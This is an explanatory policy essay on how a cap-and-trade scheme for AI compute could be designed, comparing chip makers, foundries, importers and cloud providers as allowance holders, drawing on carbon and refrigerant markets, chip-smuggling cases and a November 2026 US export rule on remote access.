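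There is no evidence yet on compliance with ETS2. It is now due to start on 1 January 2028, a year later than planned, and the first deadline for surrendering allowances appears to be 31 May 2029, according to The Rio Times' *Why the EU Fuel Carbon Market Faces a Delay Fight* (2026). In late November 2026 the prime ministers of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia asked for a further delay until 2030, partly out of concern for household purchasing power. Climate ministers from eight other countries wrote to oppose any delay. Voters and politicians have evidently noticed that households will pay, even though fuel suppliers will hold the allowances.

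Politics may also explain why the EU's first scheme is downstream. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that European governments wanted to leave out road transport, which already paid high fuel taxes. Exempting drivers is hard when the duty to hold allowances falls on refineries. Metcalf and Weisbach add that giving free allowances to large emitters may have helped win over industries that could have blocked the scheme. A government that copied the EU ETS for compute would therefore copy a political compromise as well as a working system of measurement.

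### Refrigerant quotas and smuggling

Refrigerant gases are in some ways more like chips than fuel is. They can stay inside a fridge or an air conditioner for years before they leak out. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of them, are powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits both upstream. It restricts each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so regulators don't have to track leaks from individual fridges. Since 2015, the EU has set yearly quotas for firms that produce or import HFCs.

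Upstream control has cut worldwide CFC production to almost nothing, but smuggling has persisted. During the American phase-out of CFCs in the 1990s, recycled gas remained legal, so smugglers labelled newly made gas as recycled. In 2018 the EU reduced its HFC quota from 93% to 63% of the average for 2009–2012. Prices rose several-fold and the black market grew. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated in 2021 that illegal HFCs amounted to 20–30% of the legal market. The estimate is rough and the agency campaigns against the illegal trade, but even half that figure would be far larger than any shortfall in the EU ETS compliance figures.

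An upstream quota is only as effective as the controls on imports. Importers can bring in refrigerant gas in cylinders or inside finished air conditioners, and since 2017 the EU has required quota for the gas inside imported cooling equipment too. A compute cap would need the same rule for chips that arrive inside servers. Chips are also worth far more per kilogram than refrigerants, and people already smuggle them past export controls.

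Regulators of ozone-depleting gases can check production reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In the 2010s, scientists noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than countries' production reports implied. They later traced much of the unexplained gas to eastern China. A compute regulator could not detect unreported chips this way and would have to rely on factory records, customs data and signs such as electricity use.

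### Fuel predicts emissions, but a chip doesn't predict compute

Upstream carbon regulation depends on each unit sold leading to the same amount of the capped activity, whoever buys it. Fossil fuels meet this condition almost perfectly, because a given fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it. Coal varies somewhat by grade, but Metcalf and Weisbach list values between 93.5 and 103.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units, a spread of only 11%, and a regulator can set a separate rate for each grade.

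Even in the downstream EU ETS, most installations calculate their emissions, typically from the fuel and materials they use. Only 274 installations, about 3%, reported using instruments that continuously measure their emissions in 2024, according to the European Commission.

Not all the carbon in fuel is emitted, but the exceptions are manageable. Nobody burns the carbon in tar, and a power station with carbon capture releases less than its fuel contains. Refineries can tell tar from petrol, so the law can exempt tar. Carbon capture is harder to deal with upstream, but Williams judged in 2012 that it was not economically viable and was unlikely to become so soon. He concluded that regulating carbon at the point of emission had no cost advantage at the time. If carbon capture became cheap, the carbon in fuel would no longer be a reliable measure of emissions, and the case for downstream regulation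 would improve.

Chips don't meet the condition under a cap on yearly use. They are more like cars than petrol. *Transportation and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading* examines four designs for American transport, three of which give vehicle makers a role. Fischer and colleagues discuss a proposal to make car manufacturers hold permits for the lifetime emissions they expect from each vehicle. They object that it would affect only new cars, would not change how much people drive, and would encourage owners to keep old, inefficient cars for longer. All three objections also apply to making chip makers surrender allowances for the compute they expect their chips to provide.

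If D had bought its 15,000 chips new under such a rule, the regulator would have assumed that every chip would run non-stop for five years. Nvidia would therefore have surrendered 43,800 allowances for each chip, or 657 million in total.

| How long D keeps the chips | Chip-hours they provide | Allowances surrendered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 394.2 million | 657 million | 262.8 million too many |
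| 5 years | 657 million | 657 million | None |
| 7 years | 919.8 million | 657 million | 262.8 million too few |

The rule would give owners a reason to repair old chips and run them for longer, because each new chip would carry the cost of 43,800 allowances. Fischer and colleagues predicted the same effect for cars. Since a cap limits total use, it doesn't matter if one chip lasts three years and another seven, as long as the regulator's assumed average is right. But as owners kept their chips for longer, the average would gradually rise and actual use would exceed the cap. The regulator could raise its assumption for future sales, but it couldn't easily go back to Nvidia for more allowances on chips that it sold years ago.

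The prediction is even less accurate if the cap counts FLOP instead of chip-hours. D's chips achieve about a fifth of their peak speed. If its engineers doubled that, the same 15,000 chips would perform 3.8 × 10^26 operations a year instead of 1.9 × 10^26. Nvidia could not know this when it sold the chips, but D or its cloud provider could measure it.

A chip also doesn't determine what its owner uses it for. This matters only if the cap treats some uses differently. A government might want to exempt weather forecasting or medical research, for example, or require more allowances for training the most advanced models. Refineries can apply different rates to tar and petrol because they are different products, but the H100 that Nvidia sells to a weather service is identical to the one it sells to D, and the weather service could later sell its chip or rent it out.

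Refrigerants show that an upstream quota can still be useful when nobody knows how long a product will last. A regulator can't predict when the gas in a fridge will escape, but each kilogram can escape only once, so limiting production also limits eventual emissions. A chip keeps providing compute for as long as it works, so limiting chip production doesn't limit the total compute those chips will provide in the same way.

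The regulator could correct the estimate later. If D destroyed its chips after three years, the regulator could return the 262.8 million allowances for the hours the chips never ran. That would give D a reason to retire its chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that D had destroyed them. If D kept the chips for seven years, the regulator could recover the missing allowances only by making D surrender more, which would make D an allowance holder after all.

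Paying owners to scrap chips that they bought before the cap is riskier, because the regulator has to guess how long the chips would have run without the payment. Mansur describes the same problem with carbon offsets, which are credits for emission cuts by firms that the cap doesn't cover. The regulator has to guess what a firm would have emitted otherwise, and the firms most eager to join are often those whose emissions it has overestimated. Suppose D plans to throw away 10,000 old chips next month, but the regulator assumes that they would have run for two more years. It would issue D 175.2 million allowances for scrapping them. If D sold these to a developer that used them to run more chips, total compute use would rise, because D would have thrown the old chips away anyway.

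The condition holds for a cap on chip production, since each chip that leaves the factory uses up exactly its own share of the limit. It nearly holds for a cap on the total stock, if the regulator knows how many chips existed at the start and how many chips have since been retired. Neither calculation requires a chip maker to predict how long its customers will run a chip or what they will use it for.

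## Chip makers as holders

If chip makers hold the allowances, each allowance is a permit to make or sell one H100-equivalent. The chip maker surrenders it once, and the buyer can then run the chip for as long as it works. Google's TPUv7 chips are faster, so a million of them would need 2.3 million allowances.

Which chips the cap covers depends on whether chip makers must surrender allowances when they make a chip or when they sell it. If the duty arises when a chip is made, Nvidia could stockpile chips before the cap starts and sell them later without surrendering any allowances. If the duty arises on sale, it misses the chips that Google designs and installs in its own data centres. A government could close both gaps by requiring an allowance when a company first sells or first uses a chip, whichever happens earlier.

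### Designer, foundry or importer

Several companies could count as the "chip maker". Nvidia designs a chip, TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, and a server maker or cloud provider imports it into the country where it will run.

A designer knows a chip's final specification, which determines how many allowances the chip needs, and can add the cost of those allowances to its price. Most of the leading designers are American, so the United States could fine them directly. But the law would have to ensure that only one company surrenders the allowances for a shared design, such as Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps develop.

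Requiring the foundry, TSMC, to hold allowances would cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at once, including those a company orders for its own use. But TSMC is under the authority of Taiwan's government, so an American cap that relied on the foundry would need Taiwan's cooperation. Because some chips fail testing, a foundry could also cheat by recording working chips as scrap.

A country with no chip designer or advanced foundry could only give the allowances to importers. Customs officers would require an allowance for every chip that arrived, including those inside servers. This system would have many more holders, and it would not cover smuggled chips or chips that the country's developers rent abroad.

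### Few firms, but some are out of reach

The case for chip makers has three premises: few firms make AI chips, the chips are easy to count, and new makers can't enter the business quickly. If all three are true, a regulator can limit the supply of new compute by watching a few companies.

The first premise is strongest for foundries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities that could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced production.

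Google's TPUs made up about 22% of the H100-equivalents that the five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. A duty that applied only to chip sales would leave out most of that compute and give other big buyers a further reason to design their own chips.

Huawei is harder to include because it designs its chips in China and has them made there, so American law can't force it to surrender allowances. It accounted for at most about 5% of the total that quarter. If China stayed outside the cap, the American duty would cover about 95% of the five designers' output at first, and that share would fall as Huawei grew.

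That growth depends on the third premise, that chip making is hard to enter. A new competitor needs a good design, an advanced factory and specialised equipment, and export controls already keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. However, Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which would weaken any scheme that relies on that concentration.

A cap could speed up that decline. Suppose an allowance costs $5,000 and Nvidia adds the full amount to its price. Huawei, which needs no allowances, could then charge $5,000 more per H100-equivalent and stay as competitive as before. At its late-2025 pace of roughly 0.9 million a year, that would bring in up to $4.5 billion a year, which it could spend on more production. The premise therefore holds better for the first few years of a cap than for a permanent cap.

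### Counting chips

Counting chips is easier than measuring what they do, but the unit of counting, the H100-equivalent, can be misleading. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The H200 runs AI models better because it has more and faster memory. Both count as one H100-equivalent because the measure uses only peak arithmetic speed. Under a cap, designers would have a strong incentive to improve memory and anything else the formula leaves out, and the regulator would have to keep revising the formula.

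Tracking individual chips after the sale is harder still. A registry could give each chip a unique identifier and follow it from the factory until someone destroys it. Ansari rates this as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Paper labels are not enough, because smugglers can swap them. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

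Smuggling does less damage to a worldwide cap on production than to export controls, because moving a chip doesn't increase the number produced. If Nvidia surrendered an allowance when it sold an H100, the chip already counts toward the cap, even if someone later smuggles it to Shanghai. But if importers hold the allowances, or if a national cap exempts exports, a smuggled chip can escape the count. The smuggling cases also show that a designer may know little about its chips once they have passed through two or three other companies.

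### The Nvidia affair

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was both a customer and a partner of Nvidia. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments that they have been investigating the company since 2024 over alleged transfers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The departments asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. They promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred", which confirms a criminal investigation but is not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. Authorities in Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own inquiries.

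Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* recounts more specific evidence, published by Bloomberg, about another Singapore company, Aperia. Aperia, then an official Nvidia cloud partner, bought 22 Dell servers containing Nvidia's H800 chips, and the servers reportedly ended up with a company in Shanghai. Bloomberg checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale. Dell confirms it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding server suppliers. The evidence doesn't establish that Nvidia knowingly helped.

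American prosecutors have also charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to the joint statement. Charges don't prove guilt, but six separate investigations make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one careless customer.

How much Nvidia knew about the smuggling of its chips is disputed. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) describes a letter in which 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it received evidence that they were diverting chips. An advocacy group organised the letter, which doesn't prove anything about Nvidia's conduct. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had already pointed to gaps in the company's checks on buyers. Nvidia's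 chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the company reinstated him in late November. If Nvidia held allowances, a regulator would need to check its sales reports against records from TSMC and the server makers.

Chips can also reach Chinese companies without smuggling. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Californian companies that buy these chips have Chinese owners. Some such companies later leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The Korea Times reports from congressional records that the US government has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers. By comparison, Aperia's 22 servers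 would contain 176 chips if each held the usual eight.

Governments and companies have responded by asking sellers to do more. A draft US rule of March 2026 would have placed new obligations on chip exporters, but the government withdrew it, and its November rule focuses on foreign data centres that rent out compute. Nvidia says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool and will hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang. These measures would help a regulator find chips, but a production cap depends more on counting chips accurately at the factory than on knowing where they are now.

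### Why the stock grows after output falls

Even a perfectly enforced production quota takes years to limit the total number of chips. Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents are running and factories make 10 million more each year. If a government halves yearly output to 5 million, the stock still grows to 25 million by the end of the first year, ignoring retired chips.

Retirements don't help much at first, because most of the chips are new. Factories made 10 million of the 20 million in the past year, 5 million the year before, 2.5 million the year before that and 1.25 million in each of the two earlier years. If every chip lasts five years, only the oldest 1.25 million will retire in the next year.

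| Year after the quota starts | New chips (millions) | Retired chips (millions) | Stock at year end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 23.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

The stock rises by half before it begins to fall. From the fifth year it settles at 25 million, because in the long run:

Stock = yearly output × working life of a chip

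If scarcity persuades owners to run their chips for seven years instead of five, the stock settles at 35 million under the same quota.

The government could instead hold the stock at 20 million chips by issuing only one production permit for each chip retired. But then factories could make just 1.25 million chips in the first year, 87.5% fewer than before, and 10 million in the fifth. Few manufacturers could survive such a sudden fall and still be ready for the recovery. A gradual cut would be easier on them, but the stock would be larger in the meantime.

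Total computing can grow even when the number of chips doesn't. If owners raise the share of time their chips are working from 60% to 80%, the same 20 million chips do a third more computing. A quota on chip production suits a government that wants to slow the industry's growth over several years, but it is a poor way to reduce total computing within a year.

### Permits in "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes a cap on the production of compute. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its "Plan A" scenario is explicitly a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build superintelligence, and they delay its development until 2040.

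The countries in the agreement let their robot and compute production grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Demand is so high that permits become the main constraint on growth, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

In the scenario, governments auction the permits, according to Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that most of the money from compute and robot permits goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 per person in 2032. With about 270 million adults, the dividend would cost roughly $12 trillion a year, or about two fifths of the American economy in 2025. The scenario's economy grows very fast, so this isn't impossible, but the permit prices are fictional and no market has tested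 them.

Plan A's cap is loose by today's standards. Its American limit for 2032 is more than 300 times the world's total computing capacity in January 2026. Accounts of the growth rate differ. Rodriguez and Cox put it at one doubling a year in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum.

Either rate would make the lag much shorter than in the 20-million-chip example. If output has been quadrupling every year, the newest year's chips make up about three quarters of all the chips ever made (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3). If output has been doubling, they make up half. At these rates, a regulator that controls new production soon controls most of the stock. Plan A's permits therefore suit the scenario's fast growth better than they would suit an industry whose growth had already slowed.

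Another difficulty is deciding which chips count. People could in principle train AI on large numbers of gaming cards and other consumer hardware. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that Plan A treats this as a future risk. If consumer production were heading for about twice its current level, governments might put those chips under cap-and-trade too, require designers to make them unsuitable for training AI, or do both by capping ordinary chips but not redesigned ones.

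Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor compute but hardly explains how they would decide which uses to permit. Production permits can't fill that gap, because they control how many chips exist but not how people use them.

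A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised the more basic problem that researchers might discover algorithms efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. No limit on chips would then stop it. Another commenter replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress. A third preferred a variant, "Plan A*", that lets research on algorithms continue but restricts the supply of compute much more heavily, and guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A* would depend on the chip quota far more than Plan A does, so leakage to a maker outside the agreement would undermine it more.

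### What Nvidia can know about Developer D

Developer D, the hypothetical firm with 100,000 H100-equivalents, shows the limits of a duty on chip makers. If all of D's chips came from Nvidia, Nvidia's sales records would list D as the customer for at most the 15,000 chips it owns. They would list the other 85,000 under the cloud providers that bought them or the server makers that supplied those providers.

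D is typical, since OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip's location doesn't reliably identify its user either. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to S&P Global figures in The Korea Times, but a delivery record would show only a Malaysian address.

Suppose D wants to expand by 20,000 H100-equivalents. If it buys new chips, Nvidia surrenders 20,000 allowances and passes their cost on to D in the price. If D instead outbids another developer for 20,000 chips that a cloud provider already owns, nobody surrenders any allowances. The total number of chips stays the same, so the cap is working as intended, but no allowance account records that D has grown by a fifth.

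New chips that a foreign cloud provider buys and rents to D count against the cap only if the duty covers exports as well as domestic sales. Even then, a chip-level cap can limit the total compute available to D and its rivals, but a regulator can't use it to find out how much D has or to stop D from taking a larger share.

### Meters and licences inside the chip

In theory, engineers could design the chip to record the missing information. A meter would count the chip's operations, and a licensing circuit would stop or slow the chip once it had used up its allowance. The chip maker would still need a permit to make the chip, but the owner would have to keep obtaining permits to run it.

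Ansari describes a design by Petrie that works this way. It spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block controls circuitry that the chip can't work without, and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To top up the allowance, the owner obtains a digitally signed licence, and the block checks the signature against a key built permanently into the hardware. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

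With such a meter, the regulator would not have to estimate how long D will run its 15,000 chips. Nvidia would surrender one production allowance for each chip, and D would then need separate allowances for the computing it did. D would save money by switching chips off, and a faster program would use up the allowances sooner. Nvidia would supply the meter, but D and the cloud providers would hold the allowances for any use after the sale.

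Other designs trade security for convenience. One puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, inside a case that detects tampering. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down. A cheaper option is to use the counters that H100s already have for operations, memory access and power. However, engineers added these counters for debugging, and owners can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

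Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale that runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| Mechanism | What it would add to a production permit | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A record of each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Evidence of which country a chip is in | Near-term |
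| On-chip metering | A count of the computing each chip does | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | A way to stop a chip that has no valid licence | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | A way to withdraw permission after the sale | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings come from a review of published work, using the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Location checks are closer to use because they rely on simple physics. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

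Metering would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop it, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. If work began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Chips sold in the meantime would have no secure meter, which would make them more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the cap.

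A proposal called "offline licensing" would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence ran out. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying later. Unlike Intel's customers, though, a firm short of allowances would want to break the lock, perhaps with a government's help. Many governments would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign regulator could switch off. They could insist that several countries approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

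## Cloud providers and data-centre operators as holders

Secure meters inside chips are years away, but cloud providers already measure their customers' computing time because they charge for it. If providers hold the allowances, each allowance permits a provider to supply one chip-hour to a customer or use one for its own work. An idle chip needs no allowances unless a customer has reserved it.

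The case for having providers hold the allowances is that they already meter and bill computing time, can cut off a customer's access, and have data centres that are few and easy to find. These claims are mostly true of chips that one firm rents to another, but less true of chips that a firm runs for itself.

### Firms that rent chips out and firms that run their own

Some data-centre operators don't rent out any computing power. Developer D, the hypothetical firm with 100,000 H100-equivalents, rents from two clouds but also operates 15,000 chips of its own, assumed here to be in its home country.

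| Firms that must surrender allowances | D's chip-hours covered | Share of D's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cloud providers | 525.6 million | 60% |
| Domestic cloud providers and operators | 657 million | 75% |
| Domestic providers and operators, and foreign cloud providers | 876 million | 100% |

If only domestic cloud providers had to hold allowances, the rule would not cover D's own 15,000 chips. At an invented price of $1.00 per allowance, D would avoid another $87.6 million a year in allowance costs for every additional 10,000 chips it ran itself instead of renting.

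Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) avoid this gap in *Governing Through the Cloud* by writing about "compute providers" instead of cloud providers. Their term includes firms such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to themselves, and they argue that an AI company shouldn't escape its duties by calling its use internal. Under a compute cap that followed this approach, D would surrender 131.4 million allowances as the operator of its own machines, and its cloud providers would surrender the rest.

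D might keep its chips in another company's building. The landlord would know how much electricity D's racks draw but would not control when they run, so the duty should fall on D.

The law also has to count each chip-hour only once. If a cloud rents chips to a reseller, which rents them to D, both firms supply the same hours. The simplest solution is to make the firm that runs the machines surrender the allowances and require nothing from the reseller. D's subscribers also use the chips when they talk to its chatbot, but the cloud has already surrendered allowances for those hours.

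### What the bills record

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a number of operations (Egan and Heim 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A cap set in chip-hours would hardly need this conversion.

A cap on FLOP is harder to apply. The bill for the 60,000 chips that D rents at home shows only the most that D could have computed, about 3.8 × 10^27 operations at peak speed all year, which is five times what D actually performs. The provider would need data from the machines to find the true figure, and a firm that charges by the hour has little commercial reason to measure it precisely.

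Bills are fairly hard to falsify because the provider and the customer both keep copies. If the provider reported 400 million chip-hours but charged D for 525.6 million, an auditor could find the difference in D's accounts. A cloud provider might give a developer free computing time in exchange for a stake, however, so the regulator would have to check hours instead of revenue. In-house use may leave no invoice, so the regulator could assume that every installed chip ran all year unless the operator proved that some were switched off.

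### Cutting off a customer

A government can't take back a chip once it has allowed its export. Egan and Heim argue that cloud access is easier to control, because a customer gets computing power only while the provider keeps the account open. A provider can therefore cut off a customer today through its ordinary account system, whereas off-switches inside chips might offer similar control in several years.

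Suppose D's domestic provider has only 500 million allowances for the chips that D rents. D uses 1.44 million chip-hours a day on them, so the allowances would run out in mid-December. The provider could stay within its limit by switching D off for the last 18 days of the year or by giving it about 5% fewer chips throughout. Either option could disrupt D's service to paying customers, and the provider would lose rent and might face a claim for breach of contract. It would therefore need a reason to stay within the limit.

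Providers sometimes withdraw large amounts of compute under government pressure. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk.

This advantage disappears when the user runs its own machines. D can switch off its 15,000 chips, but no separate company can do it if D refuses.

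### Finding the data centres

Large data centres are easy to spot, and a few of them can hold a large share of compute. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. That figure covers only the sites that Epoch AI has found, so it doesn't measure how much compute is elsewhere.

Developers are also becoming less dependent on single large sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that limits on power, cooling and space are pushing companies to connect separate buildings, campuses and even regions. Google has introduced a network design for this, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart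 and presents them to the customer as one cluster. Location still matters, because long distances slow communication between chips.

Linked sites are a modest problem for a cap on total use. Each site has its own chips and records, and the holder adds up the recorded use. A training run spread over ten buildings needs as many allowances per chip-hour as one in a single building, though inspectors would have more places to visit and small sites would be harder to spot.

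### Customers who split their work

The same reasoning applies to a customer that uses several providers. Suppose D divides its 60,000 domestic chips equally among three clouds. Each cloud surrenders 175.2 million allowances, and the total is still 525.6 million. D gains nothing by splitting its work, using a false name or renting through a reseller.

Splitting work among providers helps a customer avoid a threshold. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would check the identity of customers whose computing exceeded a set number of operations, and report high-risk customers to the government. A developer could stay just below that number at each of five providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work together against evasion, and they ask the government to explain how competitors can share information without breaking antitrust law.

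A plain cap on chip-hours avoids much of this difficulty because the regulator doesn't need to know who the customers are. The regulator needs their identities only if some customers face different rules, such as a limit on how much any one developer may use. Resellers are then a serious problem because the provider may know the reseller but not the firm using the compute.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

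Heim and colleagues propose four functions for compute providers. A cap needs some of them more than others.

| Function | What the provider would do | Does a plain cap on chip-hours need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models, data and infrastructure against theft and attack | No |
| Record-keeping | Keep high-level records, such as each customer's compute use | Yes, although fleet totals might be enough |
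| Verifying | Check customers' identities and some facts about their work | Only if the rules differ by customer or use |
| Enforcing | Restrict or refuse access for customers who break the rules | Yes, if refusing is the only way to stay within its allowances |

Customer confidentiality limits what a cloud provider can verify. A hospital or a rival AI company may have good reasons to keep its code and data from its provider. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use non-confidential information to tell how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training. But without access to the code and data, a provider can't currently check what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which would let customers prove such facts without revealing the data, could eventually help.

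A regulator that requires one allowance per chip-hour for both training and serving doesn't need to tell them apart. If training needed more allowances than serving, every developer would have a reason to make its training jobs look like serving. Heim and colleagues say that making these classifications robust to evasion is an unsolved problem.

### Private firms doing a regulator's work

Governments often make private companies enforce public rules. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and to banks, which must look for money laundering. Cloud companies must already report child sexual abuse material.

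A provider may turn away legitimate customers. If it faces a heavy penalty for serving the wrong firm and none for refusing a legitimate one, it will refuse whenever a case looks doubtful. A small foreign developer with a complicated ownership structure would probably suffer more than a well-known one. A plain cap requires much less judgement, because the provider only has to match its supply to its allowances.

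But the provider would still decide who got the scarce chip-hours, and it might favour its own lab and developers it has backed. Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic. A provider might also record some of a favoured developer's use as idle time.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators in the United States and Britain have investigated these relationships. But they expect their own proposals to have a limited effect on competition, since the proposals would apply only to large providers and to customers with workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cap, which would make compute scarce for everyone, because checks on a few big customers don't change the amount of compute available.

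Letting an AI developer bring its own allowances to any provider would reduce the conflict, even if the provider still had to surrender them. Separate accounts for the provider's in-house use, checked by an outside auditor, would deal with the risk of false records.

### What happened to the proposals

In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of record-keeping by providers and wanted to extend it to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the customer-identification rule it had proposed a year earlier.

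Customer checks returned through export controls. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls for the Commerce Department, warned chip sellers about cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. Mondaq reports that the bureau treated such training as a sign of possible military use. A Federal Register document goes further in its conditions for exporting certain chips to China, requiring the company that receives the chips to check its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

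The rule of November 2026 goes much further. It requires foreign data centres to perform three of Heim and colleagues' four functions: keeping records of certain customers, verifying who owns them, and refusing them large amounts of compute unless they have a licence. It does little for the fourth, security, and removes an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Egan and Heim had advised against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access, partly because it would encourage China to build its own capacity. The new rule allows licences, so it isn't a ban, but its threshold is low.

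### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. It took effect on publication three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

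Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for "covered companies". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

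"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability of prohibited use, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the supplier must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether any customer has direct or indirect owners in the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt.

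If a data centre begins to supply covered companies above the threshold after the sale, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that played no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' foreign data centres get no exemption. Suppliers also have to warn buyers about the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers remote access used to train or supply models for covered companies. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a company elsewhere to do the training.

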